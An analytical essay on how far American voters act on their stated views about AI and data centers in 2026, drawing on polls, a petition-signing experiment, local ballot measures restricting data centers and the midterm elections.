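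An open question gives the lowest figure because people have to think of AI themselves. That makes it a good measure of what is already on voters' minds, but a severe test in an election year, when they have many other issues to mention. In the New York Times/Siena poll, the economy came first with 22% and AI tied for 19th place. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran topped Gallup's October list of priorities.

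The exit poll gives the highest figure because voters can call any number of issues major factors. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took the result to mean that a majority considered data centers a top issue. CBS News itself was more careful, reporting that data centers were not the most crucial issue. A voter can sincerely tell one pollster that data centers were a major factor and tell Cygnal that the economy drove her vote, especially if she blames data centers for her electricity bill.

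The low figures suggest that few people will choose a candidate because of AI alone, but not that voters are indifferent to what the senator does about the testing bill. Buchanan reported that AI ranked last among the options when people said what drove their vote. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Mills gives neither the sample size nor the exact wording, so the 1% is best read as "very few".

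### Petitions people said they would sign

Battiston and colleagues, who tested made-up political statements about AI, also gave people a chance to act. Their late-2024 survey in the United States, Germany and Italy first measured how much people knew. Each person earned 50 US or euro cents if they had correctly answered one randomly chosen knowledge question.

When asked how systems such as ChatGPT work, 24% of the control group, which read no political statement, correctly chose prediction over a predefined set of rules or a form of intelligence that replicates the human brain. Blind guessing among the three options would have produced 33%, so many people must have had a wrong idea of how the systems work rather than none. When estimating the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country, about 12% came within five of the correct figure, and most people guessed too high.

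People answered questions about policy even when they knew little. In the control group, 64% said they wanted politicians to intervene, but the question allowed only yes or no. When people had to describe in their own words how the technologies were affecting jobs, about three in ten gave no opinion that the researchers could classify, so some of the 64% probably had no real opinion about intervention either.

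The researchers then showed all respondents three petitions on Change.org, a public petition site, and asked which one, if any, they were willing to sign. The pessimistic petition matched a statement that promised to protect workers from AI, the optimistic one a promise to promote AI, and the balanced one a promise to do both. Almost 43% of all respondents said they would sign one, and about 3% did.

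| Petition | Willing to sign (control group) | Share of actual signatures | Rough share of willing people who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 17% | 36% | 6% |
| Balanced | 16% | 52% | 10% |
| Optimistic | 12% | 12% | 3% |

The last column is approximate because it compares the control group's intentions with signatures from all participants. Still, people who chose the optimistic petition seem to have been the least likely to follow through by signing, and those who wanted both growth and protection the most likely.

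The 40 of every 43 willing people who did not sign the petition may still have been sincere. The polling company did not let the researchers put the link next to the question about signing, so it appeared only on the survey's final screen, after more questions, when people were about to finish. They had to click the link, leave the survey for another website and put their names to a public petition. If each of those three steps lost 60% of the people who reached it, for reasons such as haste or privacy, only 6.4% would remain (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). That would reduce 43% to just under 3% even if everyone had meant what they said.

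A sincere supporter might also have thought the petition was pointless. Each one started with about 30 fake signatures, which the researchers had added so that real signers would not worry about standing out. To learn how much of the gap has to do with AI, a survey would need a petition on an issue people rank highly, such as healthcare costs, with the link in the same place. If 3% signed that one too, the gap would reflect people's reluctance to sign petitions more than their views on AI.

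Battiston and colleagues note that 3% of the US population would amount to 6.8 million signatures. That estimate is too high because it assumes that everyone would receive a link at the end of a survey that had just made them think about AI.

### When political statements reduce willingness to act

The political statements affected people's policy views differently from their willingness to sign a petition. The balanced statement raised demand for intervention but made people 3.5 percentage points less likely than the control group to say they would sign. The optimistic statement lowered demand for intervention and reduced willingness to sign by 3 points. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention the most but had no clear effect on willingness to sign.

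Fatigue seems unlikely to explain the decline in willingness to sign. Readers of the pessimistic statement also had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue, yet they were as willing to sign as the control group, which had no such requirement. The decline came mainly from people who had no well-defined view of the technology beforehand. Hearing that AI would bring both gains and losses may have convinced them that politicians should do something but left them less sure what.

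In the United States, the optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign by about 5 points. The estimates for Germany and Italy were between 1 and 3 points, which could be due to chance, as could the differences between countries.

The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is too broad, since the pessimistic statement did not reduce mobilization potential. The effect was on what people said they would do. The researchers could not match actual signatures to the statements people had read, so they don't know whether any statement changed how many people signed.

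The changes in policy views were also short-lived. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no differences between the groups. Half of the participants said they had become or would become politically active on the subject, but mostly by talking about it with family, friends and colleagues.

Battiston and colleagues suggest that politicians had avoided AI because they had little to gain from raising it, but two years later many American candidates were campaigning on data centers.

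### Protests, permit pauses and local votes

Opposition to local data centers, which rose sharply in 2026 polls, has led to much more visible action than general worry about AI has. *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (Arria, 2026) includes a photograph of a protest outside an industry conference in Austin, Texas, on September 2, and Annenberg mentioned protests in dozens of states. Protests show that some people care a great deal, but a few dozen residents can hold one even if everyone else in town disagrees with them.

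Officials in New York and Texas decided to pause permits for large data centers, so the pauses mainly show what officials wanted or thought voters wanted. Texas politicians felt pressure to act. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic candidate for governor, called on Governor Greg Abbott to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser, said at the event Mills covered that Abbott and Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, both grew more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Mamo acknowledged that he had not seen either governor's internal polling.

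Local ballot measures are better evidence because they let a whole community vote in secret on a question that a small group has raised. In February, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centers. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the November ballot. The developer's deal reportedly fell apart over the summer, but voters still overturned every rezoning by majorities of about 80%, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026). In Ashville, Ohio, a similar majority threw out the village's agreement with a company that planned two data centers and a gas plant.

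The results were much the same elsewhere. On November 3, voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition and rejected 13 measures favoring data centers, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026). The restrictions included five complete bans and twelve partial ones. Six earlier votes in 2026 had all gone the same way. Lundry's count is 46 of 47, and the difference seems to come partly from Maine, where he lists seven moratoriums and Bonatesta lists three. By Lundry's figures, the side favoring restriction won 73% of roughly 260,000 votes.

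These ballot results fall in about the same range as the polls, although the places that voted were not a random sample. Among people who took a side, 72% opposed a local data center in Gallup's March survey and 81% did in Annenberg's summer survey. Agreement bias can't explain the ballot results, because opponents of data centers won both when they needed a "yes" vote and when they needed a "no" vote.

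Support for restricting data centers was nearly as high when votes had consequences. The side favoring restriction averaged 81% in ten advisory votes, compared with 79% in six votes on specific projects and 78% in four on complete bans. These majorities favored restriction even though communities that block a data center may give up jobs and property tax revenue.

Wording may have mattered at the ballot box as it does in polls. Support for restriction averaged 76% where the measure used the words "data center" and 64% in the nine places where it didn't. Those nine include Harwood, North Dakota, the only place where restriction lost. About three-quarters of 430 voters there rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. Without Harwood, the lower average rises to about 69% and the gap narrows from 12 points to 7. The towns also differed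 in other ways, so wording may account for less than 7 points.

Voters in a few dozen places aren't a representative sample of the country, especially since measures tend to reach the ballot where someone has proposed a data center or organized against one. But a statewide poll in Ohio, which held 21 of the votes, suggests these communities were not unusual. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October survey by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor at the same event as Buchanan, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that voted for restrictions.

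### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and commentators disagreed about how much AI contributed. Hashim (2026) concluded in Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, that AI had decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. In a later issue, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) added in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI had probably been connected to issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption.

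Others gave it a larger role. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) argued that opposition to data centers helped shape key races, and Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) took a similar view. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) noted that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

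Those victories are weak evidence, because Democrats did unusually well almost everywhere. The same problem affects the record of super PACs, the campaign groups that can raise unlimited money. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by the AI industry's super PACs lost, but many Republicans without such backing lost too. A useful comparison would match candidates who campaigned on data centers with similar candidates in similar districts who didn't.

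Campaigns behaved as if the issue moved votes. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements about holding technology companies accountable, compared with two such advertisements from Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024. The group, which campaigns against large technology companies, argues that more than 130 campaigns would not have reached the same conclusion without careful polling and message testing.

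But they did not all reach it independently. Hashim and colleagues found that the Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI and data centers in its suggested messages for almost half of the key battleground races. Many of the advertisements also connected technology companies to the cost of living or corruption, so they may have worked by reminding voters of those subjects. Total spending was $60 million by one estimate, or less than $500,000 per race.

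A poll for the advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue* (2026). That lead may partly reflect Democrats' general popularity that month.

CBS News' exit polls are more informative because they compare people's opinions with their votes. Most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Their opposition was apparently strong enough to decide a local ballot measure but not to change which party they voted for. Voting against a data center and for a Republican is consistent, since a ballot measure lets voters reject the data center without giving up anything else they want from a candidate.

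### Which stated views people act on

Opposition to local data centers is the stated view that people have acted on most. They protested and collected signatures, and when their neighbors could vote on the issue, large majorities agreed with them. This is much weaker evidence that Americans will act on their worries about AI itself. Lundry calls the midterms an affordability election in which data centers were the part voters could see. Buchanan's focus groups described data centers as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", which is closer to a complaint about the industry, but the ballot measures were mostly about land use and construction.

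Support for regulating AI has had no comparable test. The petitions come closest, but they show only that a few people will sign a vague call for regulation at the end of a survey. A state referendum on mandatory safety tests could be more informative, since opponents would have money to spend on advertising, as food companies did against labels for genetically modified food.

People have acted least on their fear of extinction, but they also have few ways to act on it. A resident of Wilmington could vote to stop a particular project, while a voter who fears extinction seldom has a candidate or measure that offers to prevent it. Hashim and colleagues mention a Montana advertisement in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction, an exception to the usual messages about bills and taxes.

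A small group of determined voters can still matter to a politician. Brad Carson, who leads a network of super PACs that favor AI safety rules, describes politics as "stitching together intense voters, even if they're a small fraction of the electorate". If 1% of voters switched from one party to the other over AI, the margin between two candidates would change by 2 points, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. Many of the 1% who told Cygnal that AI drove their vote would presumably have supported the same party anyway. If only a quarter of them switched, all in the same direction, the margin would change by half a point, enough to decide a very close race.
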